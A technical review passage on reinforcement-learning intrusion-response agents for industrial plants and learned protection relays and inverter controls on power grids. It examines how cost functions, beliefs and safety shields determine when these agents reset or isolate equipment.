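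The agent earns its highest rewards when no alert follows an action, but this is an unreliable sign of success because cutting a device off can stop the alerts without helping the plant. Alerts can also persist without an attack. If a legitimate software update keeps a device unusually busy, the alerts continue after the first restriction, and EAIRS may escalate to killing a process that the plant needs. Running the detection again, as Panzieri and colleagues suggest, would be safer here.

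Another risk is that EAIRS may end an action while the attacker is still present. After the fixed rules act on a device, EAIRS automatically restores the device's previous configuration once a waiting period has passed. Elicha and Lopez give no figures for false alarms or for the effect of the responses on energy generation, so their experiments show that EAIRS can stop attacks on computers but not that it is safe for a running process. They intend it as a first response that gives human experts time to investigate.

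### Commercial blocking and its use in plants

Plant owners can already buy equipment that blocks traffic unattended. Stormshield's *Industrial cybersecurity and operational protection* advertises firewalls with an intrusion-prevention engine that identifies and blocks malicious traffic on industrial networks. The engine examines each packet in the context of the traffic around it, which does not require a learned model. Stormshield also offers detection rules that alert instead of blocking, which an owner might prefer because they work, in the company's words, "without blocking your production". These are the vendor's own claims, and they don't show how often the firewalls block legitimate commands.

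Researchers describe plants as reluctant to use automatic responses. In 2014, Panzieri and colleagues wrote that most intrusion-prevention systems responded passively, by informing an administrator. A year later, Cazorla and colleagues wrote that most critical infrastructures had no active response system. Elicha and Lopez still describe industrial sites as avoiding automated response, mainly because a mistake could disrupt a critical process. These are general assessments rather than counts of sites, and they do not separate learned detectors from fixed rules. Sales figures alone would not show how many detectors are allowed to block, because an owner may have left a product that can block in alert mode.

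## Learned agents that reset and isolate control computers

EAIRS uses its learned agent only when its fixed rules do not recognise an anomaly or keep failing. Other researchers let a learned agent choose every response, including whether to restart a controller that is running a process. They train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which engineers assign a penalty to each compromised computer, each disrupted process and each response, rather than specifying when the agent should act. Training produces a strategy that keeps the expected total penalty low, so the penalties determine how readily the agent interrupts the plant.

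### Beliefs, actions and total cost

At each time step, the agent receives uncertain signs of an attack, such as alerts or unusual traffic, and chooses an action. It cannot directly observe whether an attacker controls a particular computer, so researchers often model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model specifies the possible hidden states, how the attacker's and defender's actions change them, which observations each state tends to produce, and the penalty for each state and action.

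Many agents keep a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state. Suppose the belief that a workstation is compromised is 10%, and then a burst of traffic arrives that a compromised workstation is eight times as likely to produce as a healthy one. The odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, so the belief rises to about 47%.

If *C*(*t*) is the cost at step *t*, training looks for the strategy with the lowest expected value of

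*J* = *C*(1) + *C*(2) + … + *C*(*T*).

The agent tries actions in thousands of simulated attacks, and training makes the actions that led to a low total penalty more likely. It can learn to accept a small penalty now, such as the one for restarting a workstation, to avoid a larger one later. In STPA-Sec terms, the agent's belief is its process model and its trained strategy is its control algorithm.

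### A simulated network with 50 controllers

*Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early industrial example, an agent trained to defend a simulated network of 25 workstations, three servers, five operator stations and 50 PLCs. The attacker starts on one computer, spreads to others and eventually tries to disrupt the PLCs or destroy the equipment. Each run simulates up to 5,000 hourly steps, or about seven months.

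The agent can investigate a computer, repair it or isolate a workstation by moving it to a quarantine network. Mern and colleagues asked a small group of cybersecurity researchers how long the actions should take and what they should cost:

| Action | Cost on a workstation | Cost on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scan for malicious software | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Examination by a human analyst | 0.05 | 0.05 |
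| Restart | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Password reset | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Reinstallation of the operating system | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The agent is penalized 0.02 for resetting a PLC and 0.04 for replacing a destroyed one. The penalty for an analyst's examination is five times that for restarting a workstation, and the examination takes eight hours and finds malicious software at most half the time. This makes the agent less likely to ask a person, although no rule forbids it.

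The reward falls by 0.05 for every hour that a PLC is disrupted and by 0.1 for every hour that one is destroyed. Mern and colleagues multiply the penalty for the agent's own actions by 0.1 so that protecting the PLCs takes priority. Resetting a PLC therefore lowers the reward by only 0.002, so one hour of disruption to one PLC lowers it as much as 25 resets do.

They compared the agent with a playbook, a script that prescribes fixed responses to each kind of alert. Both kept every PLC running in 100 simulated attacks, but the agent's actions caused nearly 30% less disruption (an average of 0.15 an hour, against 0.21 for the playbook). The agent also left slightly fewer computers compromised (0.56 on average, against 0.63).

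The agent's advantage was clearer when the attacker behaved differently from the one in training. Against a faster attacker, the agent still protected every PLC, while the playbook ended with an average of 0.45 PLCs offline. As the attacker became better at hiding, both eventually failed, but the playbook failed sooner. In the original test, a hand-written strategy using the agent's belief estimates did much worse than either, ending with 5.6 PLCs offline. Good estimates of the hidden state are evidently not enough without a good way to choose actions.

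Even the agent's lower average cost of 0.15 an hour is equivalent to 15 workstation restarts, or three reinstallations, every hour in a network of 33 computers. Many of the actions may have been harmless scans, but the reported averages do not separate scans from restarts.

The simulation also doesn't model a physical process. Each PLC is working, disrupted or destroyed, and the agent receives this status. The simulation can therefore show that the agent protects PLCs from an attacker, but not how resetting a PLC affects the furnace or tank it controls.

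### Three computers and two water tanks

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, study a smaller plant in more detail. Two operator stations and an engineering workstation supervise two PLCs, each controlling a water tank. The attacker already has access to the office network. To tamper with the tanks, the attacker must discover the three supervisory computers, scan one, break into it and inspect it to learn how it controls the PLCs.

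The agent has seven choices at each step: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset restarts the machine, renews its passwords and changes its network address, which removes the attacker's access. It can also interrupt operations for a while. For example, the supervisory computers can't communicate with a reset PLC until they have its new address.

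The agent cannot observe how far the attacker has got. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the subnets, one for each supervisory computer's traffic with the office network, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory network. Normal work produces packets too, so a high count may come from an engineer updating a PLC rather than an attacker.

Le and Stadler's best method uses a particle filter to convert these counts into a belief. The filter keeps 500 guesses about the complete state of the system. After each step, it calculates what could follow from each guess and favours the guesses that best explain the new counts. If a tank is corrupted in 200 of the 500 guesses, the belief that it is corrupted is 40%. The agent receives a separate set of probabilities for each computer, for each tank and for the attacker's last action, because the 7,500 possible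 combinations would be too many to learn from efficiently. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) applies an earlier version of the method to a simulated office network. That version gives the agent only one guess drawn from the set.

### From recorded traffic to a trained strategy

Le and Stadler built an emulated plant to learn which packet counts accompany which attacks. Each computer, PLC and tank is a separate software container, and the containers exchange real network messages. The attacker's container carries out real techniques such as network scans and password guessing. Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds over 14 days.

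This was far too little data for a complete model. They estimate that covering every combination of system state and defensive action would need about 100 million periods, or roughly a century of recording. To make the problem manageable, they assume that the packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. The model therefore ignores any effect that a corrupted tank or the agent's own resets have on traffic, so a burst of reconnection messages caused by a reset could look like part of an attack.

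Training uses a much faster simulation that draws its packet counts from the recordings. One training run simulates 50,000 attacks of 100 steps each, equivalent to almost five years of operation, but the strategies converge in about an hour on a laptop processor. Le and Stadler trained against three attackers. One takes the shortest route to a tank, another explores the network before tampering with anything, and the third avoids recently reset machines.

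They then tested each learned strategy in the emulated plant, with 20 episodes per attacker. The belief-based agent, which estimates the system's hidden state, did nearly as well as an idealised agent that observes the complete state and the attacker's actions. It also did better than agents that received only the latest packet count or the last four. Surprisingly, the agent with four counts tended to do worse than the agent with one.

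The belief-based agent performed worse in the emulated plant than in the simulation. Le and Stadler expected this, since they had optimised the strategy for a simplified model. The emulated plant also differs from a real one, because its tanks are software and the agent had already trained against all three attackers. The agent beat a simple threshold rule in the simulation, but the emulation results do not include that rule, so they do not show whether the advantage holds under more realistic conditions.

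### When a reset is worth its cost

The threshold rule is useful for understanding what the costs mean. Le and Stadler assign these values to each step:

| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computer scanned by the attacker | 0.2 |
| Computer under the attacker's control | 1.5 |
| Computer inspected for ways to control the PLCs | 3.5 |
| Tank corrupted | 10 |
| Reset of one computer | 2 |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |

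If *p* is the belief that a tank is corrupted, its expected cost for one step is 10*p*. The rule resets the tank when this exceeds the cost of a reset:

10*p* > 3, so *p* > 0.3.

The agent resets a tank when it puts the probability of corruption at 31%, but not at 29%. If these beliefs are accurate, 69 out of 100 resets made at 31% interrupt a healthy tank. Under the cost function, those resets are still good decisions because the penalty for each corrupted tank is so high.

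A strategy that looks ahead may act even sooner. Suppose the agent could learn the tank's true condition by waiting one step. If the tank is corrupted, waiting brings a penalty of 10 for the extra step plus 3 for the reset that follows. Resetting at once is then better when 13*p* > 3, or when the agent's belief that the tank is corrupted is above about 23%.

The same rule is much slower to reset computers. The penalty for a computer that the attacker certainly controls is 1.5 per step, less than the 2 for resetting it, so the rule resets it only once the attacker has probably inspected it as well. If the computer is either healthy or inspected, the estimated probability of inspection must exceed 57% to trigger a reset. The learned agent can reset a computer earlier because its training includes the penalties for what the attacker does next.

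### A fixed price for a reset at any moment

Resetting a tank process carries a fixed penalty of 3. The model cannot vary this penalty with the water level because it has only two states for a tank, working and corrupted.

The 10,000-litre tank gains 20 litres a second while its inlet valve is open. If a reset at 5,500 litres puts its PLC out of action for a minute and the valve stays open, the level rises only to 6,700 litres. If the same reset starts at 8,900 litres, the tank overflows after 55 seconds. A working PLC would have closed the valve within five seconds, at 9,000 litres, so delaying the reset by one 30-second step would have prevented the overflow.

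Engineers could replace the fixed cost with *c*(*x*), where *x* describes the state of the tank, and reset only when

10*p* > *c*(*x*).

If an overflow adds 20 to the usual cost of 3, *c*(*x*) is 23 when the tank is nearly full and the valve is open. The left-hand side cannot exceed 10, so an agent following this rule would not reset the tank at that moment. But the agent would also need the water level and the valve's position, and packet counts contain neither, so it has the authority to interrupt a tank without any measurement of the water in it.

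Le and Stadler acknowledge that they do not yet consider operational safety. They also assume that resets take effect immediately, which leaves out the minute in which the tank overflows. They plan to add safety constraints and test the method on an industrial test bed with a partner company. In *Cyber Incident Strategy for the Process Industry*, the practitioner Koelemij (2026) supports such constraints, arguing that a poorly executed response can complete the damage an attacker began.

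### Costs that include the process

Some researchers do give the agent information about the process. Elicha and Lopez describe a 2024 design by Bashendy, Tantawy and Erradi for a simulated chemical reactor, in which the agent receives physical measurements such as temperature as well as alerts. Its reward depends on the quantity and quality of the product and on how close the reactor is to a hazardous state. Blocking traffic can therefore reduce the reward more when the reactor is near a limit. The design improved on a rule-based system by 59.5% in simulation.

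Elicha and Lopez tested EAIRS with real PLCs and field devices, but its reward does not make the agent gentler with critical devices. They multiply the whole reward by a number that represents how critical the device is. If no alert follows, a mild action with a penalty of 0.1 earns 0.9 on the most critical device, and a harsh one with a penalty of 0.5 earns 0.5. On a device one fifth as critical, the rewards are 0.18 and 0.10, so the order of the two actions is the same. To make the agent gentler with more critical devices, the reward would have to increase the penalty for those devices relative to the benefit of stopping the attack.

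More detailed penalties do not necessarily make an agent behave better. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) criticise the common practice of combining many penalties, because it sets "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between states and actions. They trained agents on two simulated computer networks and compared complicated rewards with simple ones, such as one point for every step in which no computer is compromised. Agents trained with simple rewards usually left fewer computers compromised. In the more realistic network, they also restored computers less often, although restoring carried no penalty.

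However, in the same experiment, the attacker disrupted the network's operational server more often with the simple reward, an average of 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03 with the standard, more complicated reward. Bates and colleagues still prefer the simple reward because the attacker gained privileged access to far fewer important computers. A plant owner might prefer the standard reward if that server ran the process.

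They also found that performance fell sharply when the attacker and defender did not take turns in a fixed order. With the best reward in the simpler network, an average of 0.9 computers were left compromised when the attacker always moved first, but 4.5 when the order was random. Real attackers do not take turns, so results that depend on a fixed order, or on simultaneous moves as in Le and Stadler's model, may be too optimistic.

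### Hierarchical agents for larger plants

The number of possible actions grows with the number of machines. Mern and colleagues limit the effect on their neural network by using the same parameters for every computer of a given type. Another solution is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a higher-level agent typically sets a goal or chooses a part of the plant, and lower-level agents select the specific actions.

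In *Autonomous and Adaptive Cyber Incident Detection and Response*, Babar, Halabi and Zulkernine (2026) use this approach for both tasks in industrial systems. Le and Stadler place it among methods that learn without a formal model of the system. Researchers using such methods don't have to describe every state and transition, but they cannot judge how close the learned strategy is to the best possible one. Le and Stadler's formal model defines a best strategy, but even with three computers and two tanks it was too large to solve exactly.

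*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) uses a hierarchy of defending agents that can quarantine whole subsystems in a simulated smart factory. A hierarchy makes it easier to learn which action to choose, but it does not make a quarantine safer. If the higher-level agent lacks information about the process, it may direct the others to isolate a subsystem when doing so is dangerous.

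### Rules that can refuse an action

A large penalty discourages an action but does not rule it out, because the agent will still act if it expects a larger penalty from an attack. Ghanem (2026) writes in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* that "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them."

In Ghanem's design, a learned agent proposes changes such as closer monitoring, stricter logins or tighter separation between parts of the network. A separate "safety shield" checks each proposal against fixed rules and replaces a forbidden one with a safe alternative, such as making no change. The rules take some account of timing, since they forbid restrictions on write commands during a safety-critical recovery. High-impact actions also need an operator's approval. The shield is limiting logic, and Ghanem wants it to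 be simpler, more transparent and more cautious than the agent.

Ghanem simulated 1,000 attacks on a factory with 74 devices. The attacker reached the process in 3.3% of them when the learned agent responded, compared with 7.1% under fixed-threshold rules. The agent also cut false positives from 22 to 11 a day. Both strategies obeyed the same safety constraints, so the comparison shows the benefit of learning when to respond but does not test the shield. Containment took 90 minutes on average, which is too long for processes that become dangerous within minutes.

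In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) test a shield directly. Their agent keeps changing the network addresses visible to an attacker rather than resetting anything. Changing the addresses makes the plant harder to map but can briefly delay control messages. They point out that the same delay may be harmless while the process is steady but leave a valve in the wrong position while the process is changing.

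BALLAST therefore forecasts the effect of each change on two tank levels and the water's pH. One level has alarm limits of 500 and 800 millimetres. To allow for forecast errors and other uncertainty, the shield permits a change only if that level's forecast stays between about 542 and 758 millimetres. Otherwise the agent has to keep the current addresses. The shield rejected about one in ten of the trained agent's proposals.

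During training, the shielded agent never pushed the process past its alarm limits, while an identical agent without the shield did so up to 12 times per episode at the start and two or three times later. This is good evidence that the shield works in the simulation. In the final comparison, BALLAST had no violations in 50 runs, the closest earlier learned design had five, and a threshold-based scheme had one. The difference between none and one could easily be due to chance. The runs lasted 30 minutes each, or 25 hours in total, so the upper 95% confidence limit on BALLAST's violation rate is still almost three a day.

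Unlike Ghanem's shield, BALLAST's uses forecasts from a neural network. This lets it take the state of the process into account, but the forecasts can be wrong or an attacker can corrupt them. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues let an attacker falsify 10% of the records used to retrain the network. The corrupted network then permitted a change that took the process outside its limits in 12.1% of trials with their defences on, and in 78.5% without them.

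Blocking an action is also easier in BALLAST than it would be in the tank plant, because keeping the same addresses for a few more minutes does little harm. If a shield blocks the reset of a corrupted tank because the level is too high, the attacker's changes stay in place. The shield would need a fallback, such as closing the inlet valve through a separate controller before the reset. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, a 2025 paper on power systems, describes a related approach that converts each proposed action into one that meets the system's operating constraints.

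### Attacks in every training run

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues based their simulator on a real water treatment plant but did not run BALLAST in the plant. Mern and colleagues, Le and Stadler, and Ghanem also worked entirely in software. Simulation is sensible for training because an agent that learns by trial and error has to make harmful mistakes. Success in simulation can show that an agent finds a better strategy than a fixed script when both face the same attackers and penalties, but not that the penalties are right or that the agent will behave well when nobody is attacking.

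Every episode in Le and Stadler's training and tests represents 50 minutes and includes an attacker. A real plant attacked once in ten years would go through about 105,000 such periods for each attack. If the agent needlessly reset a tank in one of every 100 quiet periods, the average cost of a period would rise by only 0.03, which would hardly be noticeable in the results, but the plant would have about two needless resets a week. Mern and colleagues' runs are more realistic in this respect, with one attack every seven months, but that is still about 17 times as often as in the example.

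The frequency of attacks also affects the belief. A filter designed for an attacker in every episode will produce too high a belief after an ambiguous burst of traffic in a plant that is almost never attacked. In the earlier example, the burst raised a belief of 10% to 47%, above the 30% at which the threshold rule resets a tank. Starting from 0.1%, the same burst raises it to only 0.8%.

Researchers are working on more realistic training. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of specialists from universities, industry and government, and proposes a way to divide the connection between a training environment and the real system into parts. But long periods of normal operation are easiest to get from the plant itself. Ghanem recommends first running an agent in advisory mode and recording which recommendations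 the operators accept or reject. For Le and Stadler's agent, this record would show how often it recommended resetting a healthy tank, and the water level each time.

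## Learned relays and inverter settings on the power grid

Ghanem's advice to run an agent in advisory mode first suits a plant where operators have time to respond. On the power grid, a short circuit can damage equipment before anyone reads an alarm. Protective relays therefore trip circuit breakers without human approval, as they did long before machine learning. The newer proposal is to let a learned model decide when to trip.

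Solar power is a large part of the reason, because it can weaken the signal that conventional relays depend on. It also gives attackers a new target, the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Researchers have trained an agent to counter such attacks by changing the settings of inverters that the attacker does not control.

### How a conventional relay decides to trip

A relay measures the current, and sometimes the voltage, in a power line. If damaged insulation lets current escape to the ground, the current in the line usually rises sharply, and the relay opens a breaker to cut off the faulty section.

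Local distribution lines mostly use overcurrent relays, which start a timer when the current exceeds a set value, the pickup current. The larger the current, the sooner the relay trips. Wu, Kalathil and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Protection in DER-Rich Distribution Grids*, use a standard curve on which the delay in seconds is

*t* = *D* × (19.61 / (*M*² − 1) + 0.491).

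*M* is the current divided by the pickup current, and *D* is a setting that scales all the delays.

The delays let several relays share a line. In the test network of Wu and colleagues, a relay partway along the line has a pickup current of 75 amperes and a *D* of 0.1, while the relay at the substation has a pickup current of 90 amperes and a *D* of 0.2. If a fault beyond the mid-line relay draws 300 amperes through both, the mid-line relay trips after 0.18 seconds. The substation relay would trip after 0.49 seconds, so it acts only if the mid-line relay has failed, and customers between the two normally keep their power.

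A relay must also not trip when there is no fault, for example during the brief surge when a transformer is energised. Engineers call tripping on every real fault *dependability* and avoiding needless trips *security*, which here does not mean cybersecurity. Lowering the pickup current improves dependability but reduces security.

Solar panels and other local generators make this compromise harder because they supply part of the fault current, so less of it passes the substation relay. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a simple line with one generator. Without the generator, a one-ohm fault draws 2.2 times the normal load current, enough to trigger a relay set to twice the load current. If the generator can supply a quarter of the load, the ratio falls to 1.995 and the relay misses the fault. With a five-ohm fault and a larger generator, the fault current is lower than the normal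 load current.

### How often existing relays get it wrong

ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by all protection system operations. A misoperation may be a needless trip, a late trip or a failure to trip.

*2025 State of Reliability* (2025), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), lists 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations on the high-voltage grid during 2024. The rate was 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. The most common causes were incorrect settings and relays that failed or malfunctioned. Misoperations contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission events that met NERC's reporting criteria in 2024.

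Regional figures for 2025 are similar. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter, compared with 4.55% for all of 2024 in WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). Bernhagen expected the Midwest's 2025 rate to stay close to the previous year's rate of nearly 6% (*Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*).

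A rate of 5.6% is harder to beat than it may look, because it is a share of operations and relays spend almost all their time not operating. According to NERC, about half of the misoperations in the Northeast happen when there is no fault. A learned relay therefore has to be tested on long periods of normal operation as well as on faults.

### A relay trained by reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues extended a 2019 design by Wu, Zheng, Kalathil and Xie, which they describe as the first use of deep reinforcement learning for power system protection. Their relay receives no messages from other relays. Its inputs are recent measurements of the local current, the state of its breaker (open or closed), and the value of a countdown timer. The breaker opens when the timer runs out. The relay can set the timer to between one and nine steps, let it count down, or cancel it.

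A neural network with a memory for earlier readings estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward expected from action *a* in state *s*. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

*R* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *b*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, *b* ranges over the actions available there, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. The relay earns a large reward for tripping on a fault in its own section and a large penalty for any other trip. Staying closed earns a small reward or a small penalty, depending on whether there is a fault to clear.

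Relays that learn at the same time would keep changing the conditions under which the others learn. Wu and colleagues avoid this by training the relay farthest from the substation first. They then freeze its strategy and train the next one upstream, which learns to leave its neighbour time to act.

Tests of the design used a simulated version of a standard 34-node distribution line. Each run combined a random hour of load and solar output from Houston with a random fault, whose resistance could reach 20 ohms. The solar panels could supply up to 30% of the total load.

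| Test | Learned relay | Overcurrent relay |
|---|---|---|
| One relay: needless trips in 5,000 runs without a fault | 0 | 0 |
| One relay: missed faults | 0.32% | 15.46% |
| One relay: failures with peak load 30% higher than in training | 0.40% | 9.8% |
| One relay: failures with peak solar capacity 30% higher | 0.88% | 22.9% |
| Two relays: missed faults | 0.38% | 13.92% |
| Two relays: coordination failures | 1.28% | 6.30% |

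The comparison is somewhat unfair to the overcurrent relay, which kept settings chosen for a line without solar panels. On that line, with a constant load, the overcurrent relays missed only 0.42% of faults. Engineers could have lowered the pickup current after adding the panels, but Wu and colleagues show that the currents of some faults overlap with those of normal loads on this line, so no single pickup current could separate all faults from normal loads. The learned relay has an advantage because it also uses the pattern of the current over time.

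It responded to 4,981 of 5,000 faults within 4 milliseconds, and never took longer than 8. The substation's overcurrent relay takes at least 98 milliseconds with its curve and settings, however large the current.

Much of that delay is deliberate, though. When the learned relays worked as a pair, the one at the substation waited only about three steps, or 6 milliseconds, for its neighbour to act first. A real breaker typically takes tens of milliseconds to open, so the substation relay would cut off the whole line before its neighbour had cleared the fault. Even the timer's longest setting, nine steps, is only 18 milliseconds. Longer delays would fix this, but a relay that also serves as a backup would lose much of its speed advantage.

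### The missing evidence about quiet periods

The absence of needless trips is encouraging, but 5,000 short runs cover little time. If each lasted a second, they would total less than an hour and a half. Assuming independent errors, that result does not rule out a rate of about 50 needless trips a day at 95% confidence.

The misoperation rate shows how much better the relay would have to be. Suppose it faces ten faults a year and misses 0.32% of them. If every fault and every needless trip counts as an operation, and *f* is the number of needless trips a year, matching the rate of 5.6% requires

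(*f* + 0.032) / (*f* + 10) ≤ 0.056, so *f* ≤ 0.56.

That is about one needless trip every 21 months. A relay that decides every 2 milliseconds makes nearly 16 billion decisions a year. If each false positive caused a separate trip, the relay could make no more than one in about 28 billion decisions to stay within that rate. Wu and colleagues suggest using the spare time to require several positives in a row. This would reduce needless trips but, as in the chemical reactor, would help less if the errors come in clusters.

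They planned to simulate a full year and to run tests with relay hardware connected to a real-time simulator. They also wanted to prove that their training method converges on a good strategy. Two years later, *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022) still listed that proof as future work.

### Newer tests of learned protection

*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2025) examined 119 studies and found high accuracy on simulated data but too little validation under real conditions. Only 16% of these studies used real-world data, according to *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026). The framework also explains that good results do not lead directly to use, because utilities trust a conventional relay after standardised tests of its specified behaviour, and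 there are no established equivalent tests for learned relays.

The same group then built a common test, *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), and used it to compare several kinds of model on four simulated grids between 20 and 345 kilovolts. The models classify 50-millisecond windows of current and voltage. The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of fault windows labelled correctly and the share of fault-free windows labelled correctly, so a model that labels every window a fault scores 0.5.

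In familiar conditions, the best fault detectors scored between 0.83 and 0.95, but on two of the grids they missed 19% to 26% of fault windows. They may have missed a smaller share of faults, since a new window starts every 5 milliseconds and a later one may reveal the fault, but a missed window can delay the trip.

Oelhaf and colleagues then changed the operating conditions and the faults. On one grid, the score of the chosen model, a random forest, fell to 0.499 when it used measurements from one end of the line, while a plain overcurrent threshold scored 0.916. The random forest labelled almost every window a fault, so with authority over a breaker it would have tripped the line before the fault occurred.

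Neural networks that worked directly on the waveforms usually did much better, scoring about 0.99 in several of the changed conditions. But the researchers chose each model by its results in familiar conditions, as developers usually do, and this favoured the random forest in eight of 12 fault-detection tests. A developer could not have told from those results that some of the forests would later fail.

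The fault-detection test also leaves out harmless switching, so a detector that scores well may not ignore it. Oelhaf and colleagues included switching in a separate test, but that test requires the model to detect switching as well as faults.

Another option is to keep conventional relays and change the inverters. *Impact of Grid-Forming Inverters on Protective Relays* (2025) reports tests in which an inverter's controls, a model of the grid and the relay's program ran on separate real-time simulators. Some relay functions assessed a fault incorrectly when the inverter limited its current one way but worked reliably when it used another. Better rules for inverters might solve part of the problem without a learned relay.

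None of these works reports a learned relay that trips equipment in service. Researchers have used models to analyse fault recordings from real grids, including those of the French operator RTE, without giving the models control over a breaker.

### Solar inverters that overcorrect

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) led CIGAR, a project on a slower kind of protective action. It trained an agent to reconfigure healthy solar inverters when an attacker has changed the settings of others. The project ran from April 2018 to March 2021 with an award of $2.5 million, according to *Cybersecurity via Inverter Grid Automatic Reconfiguration (CIGAR)* (Arnold and Peisert, 2020).

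An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. Many inverters also help control the voltage by following two curves. The Volt-VAR curve sets how much *reactive power* the inverter supplies or absorbs. This is power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The Volt-Watt curve reduces the inverter's ordinary power output when the voltage is too high.

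Manufacturers can change these curves remotely, so an attacker who breaks into a manufacturer's system can change them too. If the attacker makes a curve too steep, the inverter overcorrects. Suppose the inverter changes its reactive power by *c* units for every volt of deviation, and each unit changes the voltage by *z* volts. If it responds fully before measuring again, each deviation is

−*zc* × the previous deviation.

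With *zc* = 0.5, a deviation of 2 volts becomes −1 volt, then 0.5, and dies away. With *zc* = 1.5, it becomes −3 volts, then 4.5, and keeps growing until the inverter reaches its limits. The voltage on the distribution line, or feeder, then swings up and down, which may damage equipment or cause other devices to disconnect.

*Cybersecurity via Inverter Grid Automatic Reconfiguration (CIGAR) Year 3 Report* (Peisert, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar condition for many inverters that respond gradually. The voltage settles if the combined effect of the slopes and the line's impedances is at most one. Above this limit, the voltage is no longer guaranteed to settle, but it does not always oscillate.

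### The CIGAR experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020), Roberts, Ngo and colleagues trained the agent on a simulated 37-node feeder where solar panels supplied half the nominal load. In each run, an attacker took over 15% to 50% of the inverter capacity at every node, then shifted and steepened the curves.

A simple, non-learned filter measures the strength of the voltage oscillation. The learned agent receives this measurement, the inverter's spare capacity for reactive power and the agent's previous action. Every 35 seconds, the agent can shift the healthy inverters' curves by up to 5% of the nominal voltage in either direction. Roberts and colleagues also tested an agent that could change the curves' slopes, but shifting the curves generally worked better.

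Training minimises the cost

15*y* + 0.05*k* + 18‖*a*‖ + 80(1 − *p*/*p*max)².

Here *y* is the strength of the oscillation, *k* is 1 if the agent has just changed the settings and 0 otherwise, and ‖*a*‖ is the distance from the default settings. The last term penalises wasted solar power, with *p* the actual output and *p*max the output available. Reducing output by 10% adds 0.8 to the penalty, and halving it adds 20. These terms favour leaving the settings alone when there is no oscillation and wasting as little power as possible when there is one.

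Roberts and colleagues trained one agent on the average readings of all the healthy inverters, then gave each inverter a copy that used only local readings. In the test runs, the attack began at 200 seconds. The agent shifted the curves shortly after 250 seconds, and the oscillation stopped almost immediately. The attack ended at 450 seconds, and the agent soon restored the default settings. Countering a morning attack on 20% of the capacity required no reduction in solar output, but countering a midday attack on 45% required some.

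These are individual runs, and Roberts and colleagues do not report how often the agent failed. Later CIGAR simulations used feeders with up to 8,500 nodes and added attacks that unbalance the voltages of the three phases. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022) applied another training method to both kinds of attack.

CIGAR's agent is designed to work far more slowly than a relay so that it does not interfere with the inverters' normal response to faults. A person could approve one change within 35 seconds but would have little time to investigate the cause. The experiment does not establish whether waiting longer would cause damage, so the time available for this action is unknown.

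The project ended without a field trial of the agent. Its partner NRECA, an association of electric cooperatives, added the software to a simulation tool for its members. In its closing slides, LBNL wrote that CIGAR "scratches the surface" and left the task of building the agent into inverters or utilities' control systems to future research.

### How a wrong setting could destabilise the feeder

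An agent that can change a curve's slope could cause an oscillation the same way the attacker does. Limiting logic could refuse any curve steeper than a fixed maximum, or remove the slope action altogether, which would lose little because shifting the curve worked better than changing its slope.

Shifting the healthy inverters' curves can start an oscillation during an attack, even though it does not make those curves steeper. A compromised inverter reacts strongly only on the steep part of its own curve, so the feeder may be calm while the voltage lies on a flat part. A wrong shift by the healthy inverters can then move the voltage onto the steep part.

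Shifting the Volt-VAR curve to the left can make the voltage too low, even without an oscillation. A full shift is 5%, or 6 volts on a 120-volt supply, so an inverter that measures a normal 120 volts responds as it previously would have at 126. It may then absorb reactive power and pull the voltage down. Peisert and colleagues describe a simpler defence that always shifts the curve to the left. In a simulation, it stopped the oscillation but lowered the voltage, which could be dangerous on a feeder where the voltage is already low.

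Roberts and colleagues present the learned agent as an improvement because it can shift the curves either way, but their cost function contains no penalty for a voltage that is too high or too low. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for a given shift whether the feeder is at 120 volts or 112, much as Le and Stadler's agent receives a fixed penalty for resetting a tank at any water level. A voltage limit that the agent cannot override would be safer than adding a voltage penalty.

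In one of the later simulations, the agent lowered the voltage so that a voltage regulator on the line would respond and help correct the imbalance. This worked well in the simulation, but if the regulator failed or responded late, customers would be left with low voltage.

### Undoing a trip and undoing a settings change

A breaker trip cuts off everyone beyond the breaker, but the outage may last only seconds. Many distribution lines have reclosers, which close again automatically because many faults are temporary. Reclosing restores the supply after a needless trip, but the recloser locks open if a fault persists.

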